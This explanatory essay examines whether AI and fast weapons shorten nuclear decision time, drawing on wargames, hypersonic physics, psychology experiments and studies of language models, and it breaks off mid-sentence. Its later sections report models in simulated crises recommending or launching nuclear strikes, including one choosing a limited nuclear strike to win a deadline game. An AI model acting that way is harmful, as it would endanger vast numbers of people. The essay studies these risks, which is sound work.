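The second effect is easy to see in conventional war. The AI Frontiers guest commentary *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles before circling American drones found and destroyed them. One military analysis called this cycle a "90-second war" that went on for months. American speed clearly left the launcher crews less time to fire, but the 90-second limit did not apply to Iran's leaders' decision about whether to fight.

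Supporters of the technology expect it to give leaders more time through earlier warning. If analysts using AI notice missiles leaving their garrisons a day before a launch, the leader has 24 hours instead of 30 minutes. Software might also help staff recognise a false alarm sooner. But early signs are ambiguous. Klare (2020), in *‘Skynet’ Revisited*, points out that a sudden movement of troops may be preparation for an attack or a routine rotation, and that software lacks the political context to tell which. A day's warning of a possible attack is still useful because the leader can telephone the other capital, but it is a weaker warning than a radar track.

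American officials have also promised faster decisions, which is different from promising time to think. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said in November 2023 that AI could speed up commanders' decisions and make them more accurate.

AI could also slow leaders down by giving them another source of advice to assess before they trust it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, where technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people at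 the table.

This was a single discussion of an imaginary tool, but it weakens the assumption that faster staff work produces faster political decisions. If a rival's planners finish in an hour, its cabinet may still argue for a week. Checking the software's advice may use up the time the planners saved, so the cabinet doesn't necessarily gain time. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that slower decisions may help leaders question their assumptions but may also cause the United States to lose the initiative.

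### What a rival knows or fears

A government can count an adversary's ships and missiles, but it can't easily observe how good the adversary's software is or how much commanders rely on it. AI Frontiers argues that this makes exaggeration likely and cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead. The compression argument holds even when such beliefs are wrong, because a government that thinks its missile launchers have become easy to find has the same reason to hurry whether or not it is right.

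In 2018 RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the military, convened a group of experts on this question. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), they warned that AI analysis combined with more sensor data could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable, which might then lead them to take more drastic steps. This was a forecast, and the experts did not claim that any government had already reacted this way.

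The closest thing to an experiment on this step is a pair of tabletop exercises reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* (2023). The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, played Green, a nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple, a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups, which differed only in what they were told about Purple's AI. One group received an estimate of the AI's capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had such systems but not how far it relied on them.

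In the opening crisis, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The groups did not differ significantly in their mix of diplomatic, economic and military tools or in the average severity of their responses. But the players who lacked the estimate chose fewer of the mildest responses and more middling ones, which they saw as a way to probe Purple. Middling responses made up 60 per cent of their choices, against 36 per cent in the other group.

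By the third round, Purple had struck Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. In this round the groups did differ significantly. Players with the estimate chose limited strikes, while players without it chose a harder conventional response and argued for "escalating to de-escalate". The two groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation about the same.

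CSIS interprets the results as evidence against the idea that AI inherently causes escalation. The same results would also be expected if uncertainty about a rival's software makes people attack harder once fighting has begun. A sample of 29 players is too small to support either interpretation strongly, because it would reveal only large effects. CSIS asks for more players, more non-Americans and more variation in the rival's AI.

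The design also leaves out the main mechanism of the compression argument. The organisers varied what players knew about Purple's AI, but not how fast Purple could act or how long players had to respond. They also scripted Purple to escalate in every round whatever Green did, so the game could not show two frightened governments pushing each other to escalate.

### How fear changes the choice

Suppose that a leader must either act on a warning or wait. Let q be the probability that the attack is real, W the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the additional loss from waiting through a real attack. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W, because it is a mistake only if the alarm is false. Waiting has an expected cost of q × L. Acting looks better when

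q > W ÷ (W + L)

If W is 100 and L, the loss from waiting through a real attack, is 25, the threshold is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, so the leader should act only when at least 80 per cent sure of an attack. If the adversary's new speed raises L to 100, the threshold drops to 0.5. The leader then has reason to act on evidence that was previously too weak, even though the evidence and the harm from acting on a false alarm are the same.

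L includes only the damage that acting could have prevented. In a nuclear attack, that includes missiles lost in their silos, but not the many deaths that would happen whether or not the president launched missiles first. A country with submarines safe at sea loses less by waiting, so its threshold stays high. W may also be far larger than L, since it includes the damage from a nuclear war started over a false alarm. If W is 1,000 and L is 100, the threshold is 0.91.

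A leader usually loses little by waiting and checking until the deadline, so an earlier deadline is itself harmful. Suppose an alarm leaves q at 0.6. A second sensor would detect 95 per cent of real attacks and give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no attack. If it detects nothing, q falls to about 0.07, and the leader waits under either threshold. If the deadline arrives before the sensor's result, the leader must decide with q at 0.6. That is below the old threshold of 0.8 but above the new one of 0.5, so the same alarm now leads to an attack.

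Each leader also has to guess what the other is thinking. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his illustration, an armed householder comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same. In a crisis between states, if one side has a lower threshold, the other has a reason to raise its estimate of q.

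This feedback may die out or may end in war. For example, suppose two governments both have a threshold of 0.5 and both put the chance of attack at 0.3. An incident raises the first government's estimate by 0.1. Its rival notices the alarm and raises its own estimate by half as much, the first government responds by half of that, and so on. The first government's estimate settles at about 0.43, below the threshold. If each government instead responded by four-fifths of the other's latest increase, the first government's estimate would climb towards 0.58, and it would attack when the estimate crossed the threshold. These invented numbers illustrate why the same fast weapon might be tolerable between calm rivals but dangerous between suspicious ones. Faster intelligence would let each side notice sooner that the other was alarmed or had stood down.

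The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing on hypersonic weapons for members of Congress, describes how a war could begin that neither side had planned. If both sides build fast weapons to hit each other's most valuable targets, each may believe it has to strike first.

A commentary in AI Frontiers objects that conventional and nuclear targeting are different tasks. In conventional war, armies want AI to find a small moving target, hit it, check the result and try again, many times a day. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance, and nobody fires them in short cycles over weeks. A system's ability to process 1,000 targets a day is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a president would use nuclear weapons.

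The objection is sound for the attacker, but the compression argument is mainly about the side that fears losing its weapons. A nuclear missile on a truck is a small moving target. If conventional targeting software can find it, its owner faces a larger L, even though the attacker's nuclear plans are as slow as ever. The RAND experts described this danger. States keep secret how well they can track each other's mobile missiles, so outsiders cannot say how much L has changed.

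### Hypersonic missiles

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The type most often discussed in connection with nuclear war is the boost-glide missile, in which a rocket releases a glider that flies unpowered through the upper atmosphere. AI Frontiers claims that hypersonic weapons use AI to steer around sensors and defences, which lets them get much closer before anyone detects them. It says this cuts the time a leader has to decide from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

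The glider's speed does not support that figure. Long-range ballistic missiles are hypersonic too, and the Congressional Research Service says a glider would not travel faster than a ballistic warhead. AI Frontiers concedes that gliders are not substantially faster.

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, calculated how a glider's flight would compare with that of a ballistic warhead of equal weight launched on the same rocket. They based the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. A ballistic warhead spends most of its flight above the atmosphere, where it meets almost no drag. The glider takes a shorter, lower path but loses speed to the air, and a glide that begins at 6 kilometres a second slows to 3 kilometres a second after 6,000 kilometres. Over intercontinental distances, the glider was modestly faster than a ballistic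 missile on the usual high arc. But existing ballistic missiles could already arrive sooner than the glider if fired on a flattened path, called a depressed trajectory.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of the total flight time. A glider aimed at a target 8,100 kilometres away starts its glide 10 minutes after launch, with 5,000 kilometres to go. At an average of about 5 kilometres a second, the glide takes another 17 minutes, for a total of 27. The leader in the baseline would then have eight minutes to decide instead of 11. That is a single-digit figure, but most of the drop from 30 minutes to eight comes from the other steps, which take 19 minutes. A ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory would leave even less time to decide.

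AI Frontiers' claim depends more on late detection, and here the evidence is mixed. Ground radar cannot see over the horizon, so it detects a low-flying glider only within a few hundred kilometres. Sayler (2024) says in *Hypersonic Weapons*, a longer Congressional Research Service report, that this late detection leaves leaders less time to assess their options. But the United States and Russia also have infrared satellites, which would detect the large rocket that launches the glider. Tracy and Wright calculated that the glider itself becomes hot enough for the older American satellites to follow it for about the first 19 minutes of its glide, and for newer ones to follow it almost to the end.

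US defence officials are less confident. Sayler reports that they consider current ground and space sensors insufficient to detect and track hypersonic weapons, and quotes Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon research chief, who said in 2018 that these weapons are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites normally track. The two views are partly compatible, because a glider can be much dimmer than a rocket plume and still be detectable, and guiding an interceptor to it requires much better tracking than detecting its approach does. Tracy and Wright think the Pentagon's interest in funding has encouraged exaggerated claims about these weapons, but their own detection thresholds come from public estimates because the real ones are secret.

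Gliders may still reduce the time leaders have to decide by making assessment harder. A ballistic missile's path shows roughly where it will land, but a glider can turn, so officers may not know whether it is heading for a missile field, a capital or another country. They would also have to wait longer for a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack. If radar first detects a glider 400 kilometres away, flying at 4 kilometres a second, confirmation comes 100 seconds before impact. A leader who waits for it has no time left to use the threatened forces, while one who trusts the satellites alone has almost as long as before. In 1979 American officers avoided a mistake by checking independent sensors, so a weapon that delays this check is dangerous even if it is no faster.

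Flight times of a few minutes are realistic at shorter ranges. Klare describes regional missiles that can reach radars or command posts in as little as five minutes. They may carry nuclear or conventional warheads, so the defender may not learn which until they land. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* gives roughly 15 to 30 minutes for American non-nuclear hypersonic missiles fired from thousands of kilometres away. Distance explains most of the difference, and an ordinary ballistic missile fired from nearby also arrives quickly.

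AI plays a small part in this. Tracy and Wright reproduce the glider's flight, including its turns, with ordinary equations for gravity, lift and drag. Software may improve the glider's navigation, but it shortens radar warning by flying low. AI Frontiers' figure of single-digit minutes is plausible for short-range attacks and for governments that depend on ground radar. The published physics does not support that figure as a general rule for an intercontinental attack on the United States or Russia.

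### Deciding sooner, delegating or making it safe to wait

A government that fears losing its weapons can delegate the authority to use them. Klare quotes Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued on the website War on the Rocks that "attack-time compression" might leave American leaders unable to respond in time. They suggested an AI system with predetermined responses that could detect an attack, decide and direct the nuclear forces. Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the proposal at a conference in September 2019. Governments have since pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

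AI Frontiers argues that leaders would refuse to delegate in any case, because they are confident in their own judgement and guard their power. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of what the military openly sought to buy, but a secret nuclear project would probably not appear in a published request.

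The Soviet Union delegated authority to retaliate in advance, for a reason similar to the compression argument. Its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built a system known as Perimeter, or the "dead hand". According to Klare, if Perimeter detected a nuclear explosion and received no signal from Moscow, it would alert launch officers who already had authority to retaliate. Russian media say the system still exists.

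Perimeter was designed to act after an explosion rather than on a warning. A Soviet leader who trusted it had less reason to launch in a hurry, because retaliation would follow even if he waited and died. In the threshold calculation, the system reduced L. It also created a risk, since a fault or a severed cable could look like the destruction of Moscow. CSIS raises a modern version of this worry, warning that states attacking a rival's military networks must avoid blinding the rival so thoroughly that they set off such a system.

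Governments can also reduce L without delegating anything. They can put more missiles on submarines, disperse their launchers or buy weapons that are harder to intercept. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think China developed gliders partly so that it could still retaliate after an American first strike and get past American missile defences. If so, China responded to its fear of American speed and accuracy by making it safer to wait, though Americans may still see the gliders as a first-strike weapon.

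Militaries already routinely delegate some conventional defence to machines because people are too slow. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation cites vehicle systems that shoot down incoming anti-tank rockets and the Aegis missile defence on warships, which crews can set to respond automatically. The foundation considers the risk of escalation relatively low because these systems react to a weapon already on its way, though they could hit a civilian aircraft by mistake. It is more worried about automatic systems that attack.

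### RAND's wargame on thinking machines

RAND ran a wargame to explore what might happen when both sides give machines such authority. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the research, says the researchers used the game to examine whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. The game was set in a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had AI and autonomous weapons.

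In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the game, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, with little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players and failed.

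China then began unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, China shot down unmanned aircraft among them. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. Wong recalls that the game changed after that. China fired a mass of missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. The American players said they would next have considered attacking China's carriers.

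RAND concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. The foundation's retelling gives more weight to other causes. The Americans could not work out the purpose of the AI-directed blockade, and both sides found it easy to attack uncrewed machines. The side that had kept humans in charge of its decisions took the most serious step, sinking a crewed submarine. Speed may have mattered in exchanges that the retelling leaves out, but the moves it describes would also make sense in a slower war.

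RAND also compared how the two sides used people and machines. The allies mostly let people decide and exposed machines rather than people to danger. China left more decisions to AI but had people aboard its submarine. RAND judged the allies' arrangement less likely to lead to escalation, though it also left them reacting to China's moves. That disadvantage gives some support to the idea that a rival's automation creates pressure to automate.

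Both the scenario and the players shaped these results. RAND calls the study exploratory, and the published accounts describe no comparison game in which the same players faced the same crisis without fast machines. Separating the effect of speed from that of the scenario would require such a game. League and Dawson, who analyse military problems at Lawrence Livermore, say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that small numbers of runs and uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming, and that games give players a strong bias towards action that real leaders do not have. The RAND game showed that a group of specialists could find a plausible route from automated blockade to missile attack, but it could not show how likely that route is.

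### Flash crashes and "flash war"

Writers on military AI often compare this danger to a flash crash, in which automated trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. In the military equivalent Klare describes, a "flash war", one country's software mistakes an adversary's move for preparation to attack and orders preparations of its own. The adversary's software detects these and does the same, and the escalation ends in nuclear war. AI Frontiers instead uses the term for a war that people begin because fast weapons have left them too little time to think.

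The comparison with markets fits best where machines can both decide and act. Cyber defences that retaliate automatically could attack each other many times before anyone noticed, as could opposing groups of armed drones. The comparison fits nuclear forces less well, because a trading program can complete a sale by itself, while a nuclear launch needs a leader's order and crews to carry it out. Trading programs also get thousands of prices to react to every second, while the events that matter in a crisis may be hours apart, and people can ask about them.

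The makers of such software would also have to build in a tendency to expect an attack, whether they meant to or not. CSIS argues that a system trained on past events would more probably underestimate the chance of war, because armed forces often increase their surveillance or move ships without going to war. In League and Dawson's nuclear wargame, AI players kept finding ways out of a crisis until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its terms. The players then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to know the cause, but the result suggests that a flash war would depend on what the machines had been told to achieve as well as on their speed.

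The comparison understates the danger in one respect. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and regulators can cancel trades made in error, but no authority can suspend a crisis between rival states or undo a missile strike. Even a short automated clash could therefore leave two governments with dead sailors, damaged radars and a public demanding a response. Leaders might still have hours to decide what to do next, but the decision would be harder because of what their software had done before they knew they faced one.

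A separate RAND study for the US Air Force found that when deterrence fails, a single technology is typically an enabler rather than a prime cause. According to the study, the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older causes of war. On that view, fast software would be most dangerous between governments that already expect an attack, have forces they fear losing and cannot tell what the other side's machines are doing.

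## How deadlines and machine advice affect judgement

A deadline damages judgement mainly by cutting short the search for evidence and other options. Suppose that intelligence reports on a possible attack are independent, that each is right 70 per cent of the time, and that each takes four minutes to obtain. A leader who acts on the first report will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Waiting 12 minutes for three reports and siding with the majority reduces the error rate to about 22 per cent, and waiting 20 minutes for five reduces it to about 16 per cent. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off.

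Waiting helps less as reports accumulate. In this example, the first eight extra minutes reduce error by about eight percentage points, and the next eight by about five. Losing eight minutes therefore matters much more to a leader who has 12 minutes than to one who has an hour.

The calculation also depends on the reports being independent. The three command posts that displayed the same attack in November 1979 shared one set of computers, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single report. Software reduces error when it brings in a second kind of sensor sooner, but turning the same sensor data into three well-written briefings may only make the leader feel surer.

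### The first option and the Cuban Missile Crisis

Time pressure also affects which options people consider. The psychologist Gary Klein found in the 1980s that experienced fire commanders rarely compared alternatives. They recognised the kind of fire they faced, thought of one workable response, imagined how it would go and, if nothing seemed wrong, ordered it. This method suits people who have fought many fires and seen the results. Heads of government have no such experience of nuclear crises, so their first idea deserves less trust, but a short deadline may leave them no time to think of another.

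President Kennedy had time to change his mind during the Cuban missile crisis. On 16 October 1962, the day he learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, he ended the first meeting with his advisers by saying that the United States was certainly going to take them out. They had mainly discussed air strikes of different sizes and an invasion. That evening Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, put forward a naval blockade as a middle course. Over the next few days the advisers split into groups, wrote out the case for each plan and criticised one another's papers. Some objected that a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor, and an air force general told Kennedy that even a large strike might miss some of the missiles. Kennedy chose the blockade and kept the strike in reserve.

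The Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear warheads, meant for use on or near a battlefield. If the United States had launched an early strike and then invaded, its troops could have faced these weapons. In a television interview that December, Kennedy said that if he and his advisers had had to act in the first 24 hours, they would probably not have chosen as prudently as they did.

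Kennedy made his best-known concession later still, on 27 October. That day a Soviet missile shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba. His advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off. That night his brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and the next day Moscow announced that it would withdraw its missiles from Cuba.

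*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the advisers' recorded discussions at 43 hours, more than 230 times the 11 minutes of decision time in the illustrative baseline. The advisers needed both that time and criticism of each other's plans to arrive at the blockade. The delay also let Soviet crews make more missiles ready, but a government that had to respond on the first morning would probably have chosen among air strikes.

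Fast software could help or harm this process. If the first option from a system such as the Pentagon's Agent Network is a strike plan with targets and aircraft already assigned, advisers may spend their time improving it, and a less developed idea such as a blockade will look vague beside it. The same software could instead show everyone a blockade, a private message and three kinds of strike at the first meeting. That would have saved Kennedy's advisers some time, but they would still have needed the days they spent finding the flaws in each plan.

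### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite other evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated the second error in a 1999 experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than students without one.

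Accepting the machine's answer is often reasonable. Suppose that software is right in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts everything makes five mistakes. Another reviewer, who checks each case, catches two of the five errors but wrongly rejects three good answers, and so makes six. If they count only the number of mistakes, both will learn from experience not to check. But if one of the five errors is a false report of a nuclear attack, catching it matters far more than avoiding three needless rejections.

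Deadlines make the problem worse because accepting the machine's answer takes a second, while checking it may take minutes. They also leave no time for the usual remedy, which is to ask someone who has not seen that answer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested who is most prone to automation bias. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice from an AI system and others from a human analyst, and they could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more.

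This suggests that a short briefing on AI could make a leader more credulous. The sample was large and international, but the participants were ordinary adults classifying aircraft on a screen, with no lives at stake and no colleagues to consult. The experiment is better evidence about an officer who first interprets a radar track than about a president who hears of it later.

### Experiments with a simulated president

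*The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of Hamburg's Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy, is named after the card that carries an American president's codes for authorising a nuclear launch. Warning systems report incoming missiles, officers offer ready-made plans for retaliation, and the player, as president, has about 15 minutes to decide. In early trials with several dozen people, most ordered a nuclear counterattack.

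The simulation reproduces the noise, the interruptions and the short list of plans far better than a questionnaire could, although players know that nobody will die. A high rate of retaliation also does not by itself show how the deadline affected them. They might have retaliated even with an hour to decide, or the list of strike plans might have influenced them more than the deadline. Separating these causes would require comparing groups of players who faced the same attack with different deadlines and different lists.

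*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 paper, compared the choices of 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China with those of language models playing similar teams. The researchers included Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme at Stanford. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed when the researchers altered the scenario. The experts did not have to decide whether to follow the models' advice, so the comparison indicates how that advice might differ from an expert's, but not whether a leader would take it.

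Participants in such experiments can stand in for heads of government in some respects. Nearly everyone, including people in high office, has a limited memory and tends to settle on a first impression. In a 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer found that political elites and the public responded more alike than scholars often assume. If advice on a screen influences students and legislators in the same direction, it may well influence a president too.

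The size of the effect is harder to generalise from experiments to presidents. A president can refuse to choose from the list, has advisers who may object, and will answer for the result. Presidents have also reached office by trusting their own judgement, which could make them resist either the machine or an adviser who doubts it. Officers know the procedures better than students do, but their job in a crisis is to prepare military options, so their choices may overstate how readily a politician would use force. No experiment has randomly assigned good and bad machine advice to serving heads of government under a realistic nuclear warning, and none is likely to.

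### What Payne's 21 games measured

Experiments on language models provide evidence about the advice a leader might receive. Payne, a strategist at King's College London, had three models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

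Press accounts of the study give both 95 per cent and about three-quarters as the rate of nuclear escalation. The figures measure different things:

- In 95 per cent of games, or 20 of 21, at least one side reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use.
- In 76 per cent, or 16 games, at least one side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender.
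- In a separate 95 per cent, both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

Even the first figure could include games in which no one fired a weapon. Payne gives each option a number, which the models did not see, and counts any option at 450 or higher as crossing the tactical threshold. Two of the options above 450 are threats.

All-out nuclear war occurred in three games at most, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe, and only the affected side learned that this was unintended. In one game GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, describing them in its written reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets", but the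 accident rule replaced them with an attack on cities.

Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. Eleven of those 12 ended in a knockout, when one side's lead in territory became large enough to win outright, and half finished well before the deadline. The wins in the table exclude games between two copies of the same model. On the scale used for the average action, 80 is a full-scale conventional assault and 175 is moving tactical nuclear weapons forward.

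| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The deadline greatly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour but barely changed the average behaviour of the other two models. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The clearest case was a contest over mining rights, which the program would award to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous, but that it had no later turn in which to recover and would otherwise certainly lose. It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

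GPT-5.2's opponents did not foresee such changes in its behaviour. In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns. On the nineteenth, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation just before GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes. A model that predicts an enemy's behaviour from past conduct may fail in the same way when a deadline gives the enemy a reason to act differently.

These deadlines set when a loss would become final, but they did not shorten the time for reasoning. The models had no clock, and the rules gave them no less time to reason in a 12-turn game than in a 40-turn one. The games are therefore evidence about an expiring ultimatum, or a war that a leader is about to lose, more than about a president with 11 minutes to assess a radar track.

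The deadline games also used different scenarios. In one, each side was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, the sides were warned of the regime's destruction and told that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. The scoring also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory.

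Even so, alarming instructions did not always produce an attack. In the first-strike scenario, Claude opened one game by ordering its forces back to their starting positions, on the grounds that the intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the feared war. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out attack on turn four. The advice a leader receives could depend heavily on which model the staff uses.

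The lack of concessions may matter more for advice than the headline percentages. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, in 6.9 per cent of choices. Kennedy's offer over the missiles in Turkey was a concession. Payne's models were playing to win, not advising anyone, so they might offer more compromises in a different role, but a staff would need to test that before relying on them for options.

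### One question, five answers

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested recommendations more directly. The study comes from CSIS and Scale AI, a company that sells decision-support software to governments. It gave eight models 151 short scenarios, varied the wording and the country making the decision, and asked each version five times with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

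The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Recommendations to use the weapons made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made none.

These results look far less escalatory than Payne's, partly because nuclear use was counted differently in the two studies. His two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear strike. Counting whole games instead of single answers could make a rare choice look common, but it would not account for a rate of 95 per cent. The remaining difference presumably comes from the scoring, the scenarios and the way each side reacted to the other. GPT-5.2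 was used in both studies, so the choice of model cannot explain its contrasting results.

The models were also inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would get a confident answer and no hint that the next attempt might contradict it. Asking five times takes little longer and would reveal the disagreement, but consistent advice is not necessarily good advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

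The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when North Korea was the state deciding, against 10 per cent for the United States in the same situations. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some openly threaten early use. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, raising the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

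The benchmark has no human answers, so it cannot show whether the models choose to threaten nuclear use more or less often than experts would. It also limits models to one choice from a fixed list. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models often chose it, especially on arms control, where every alternative they proposed was a form of conditional cooperation. The list did not include this kind of bargain, which a diplomat might suggest first.

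Users can also change how aggressive the advice is. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter used an existing wargame in which one model plays eight fictional nations over 14 days. They ran each version ten times with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from minus 2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

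Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero cut the average score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. The nuclear actions disappeared, although there had been only about six across the ten original runs. A short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results weaken the claim that language models have a fixed tendency to escalate. But an instruction of fewer than 50 words halved the score, so whoever writes the instructions has great influence over the advice, and a different instruction might raise the score. The game did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so the results do not show whether the advice was prudent or gave too much away.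 Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

### Influence without deference

Many people doubt that a president or prime minister would let a chatbot decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Leaders guard their authority, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of that decision. Payne notes that nobody proposes to hand it to language models. The experts at the Carnegie workshop questioned their imaginary AI assistant closely before they would trust it, and the least experienced people in Horowitz and Kahn's study leaned slightly against the machine's advice.

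There is good reason to doubt that a leader would obey a machine's recommendation to launch, but software could still affect the decision earlier. Leaders depend on staff to select facts and prepare options, and the staff may use software for both. Suppose that analysts have 200 reports and the software puts 12 at the top. If one of the other 188 says that the adversary's troops are going home, the president may never learn of it, even while exercising independent judgement. The president may also never see a compromise that the software ranks ninth if the briefing has room for only three options.

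The leader may not know that software was involved if an analyst accepts its summary, a colonel shortens the analyst's paper, and an adviser presents the result as the view of the intelligence services. Each of them may trust a machine more readily than the leader would, and each also has a deadline.

No experiment has yet measured this influence on heads of government. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether the models' tendencies alter people's decisions, since their own benchmark measures only the tendencies. Researchers could test this by giving experienced teams the same crisis and evidence while varying which facts and options the software puts first. Until someone does, the case for indirect influence rests on how staffs work and what psychologists know about defaults and first impressions. This is enough reason to take the influence seriously, but it doesn't show how often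 decisions would change.

### Generated scenarios and the chance of attack

Language models can also write detailed accounts of how a crisis might unfold, including an enemy's motives and a timetable. Planners have long used invented scenarios to prepare for surprise, but a leader who reads a vivid account of an unlikely attack may come to think it more likely.

In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found evidence that professional forecasters judge an outcome more likely when a scenario includes a cause for it. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and the average estimate was 0.14 per cent. A second group considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations, and gave it 0.47 per cent. The second scenario cannot be more probable than the first, because it includes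 the first and adds another event.

A generated scenario is usually no evidence that an attack is coming. Evidence changes the odds by this rule:

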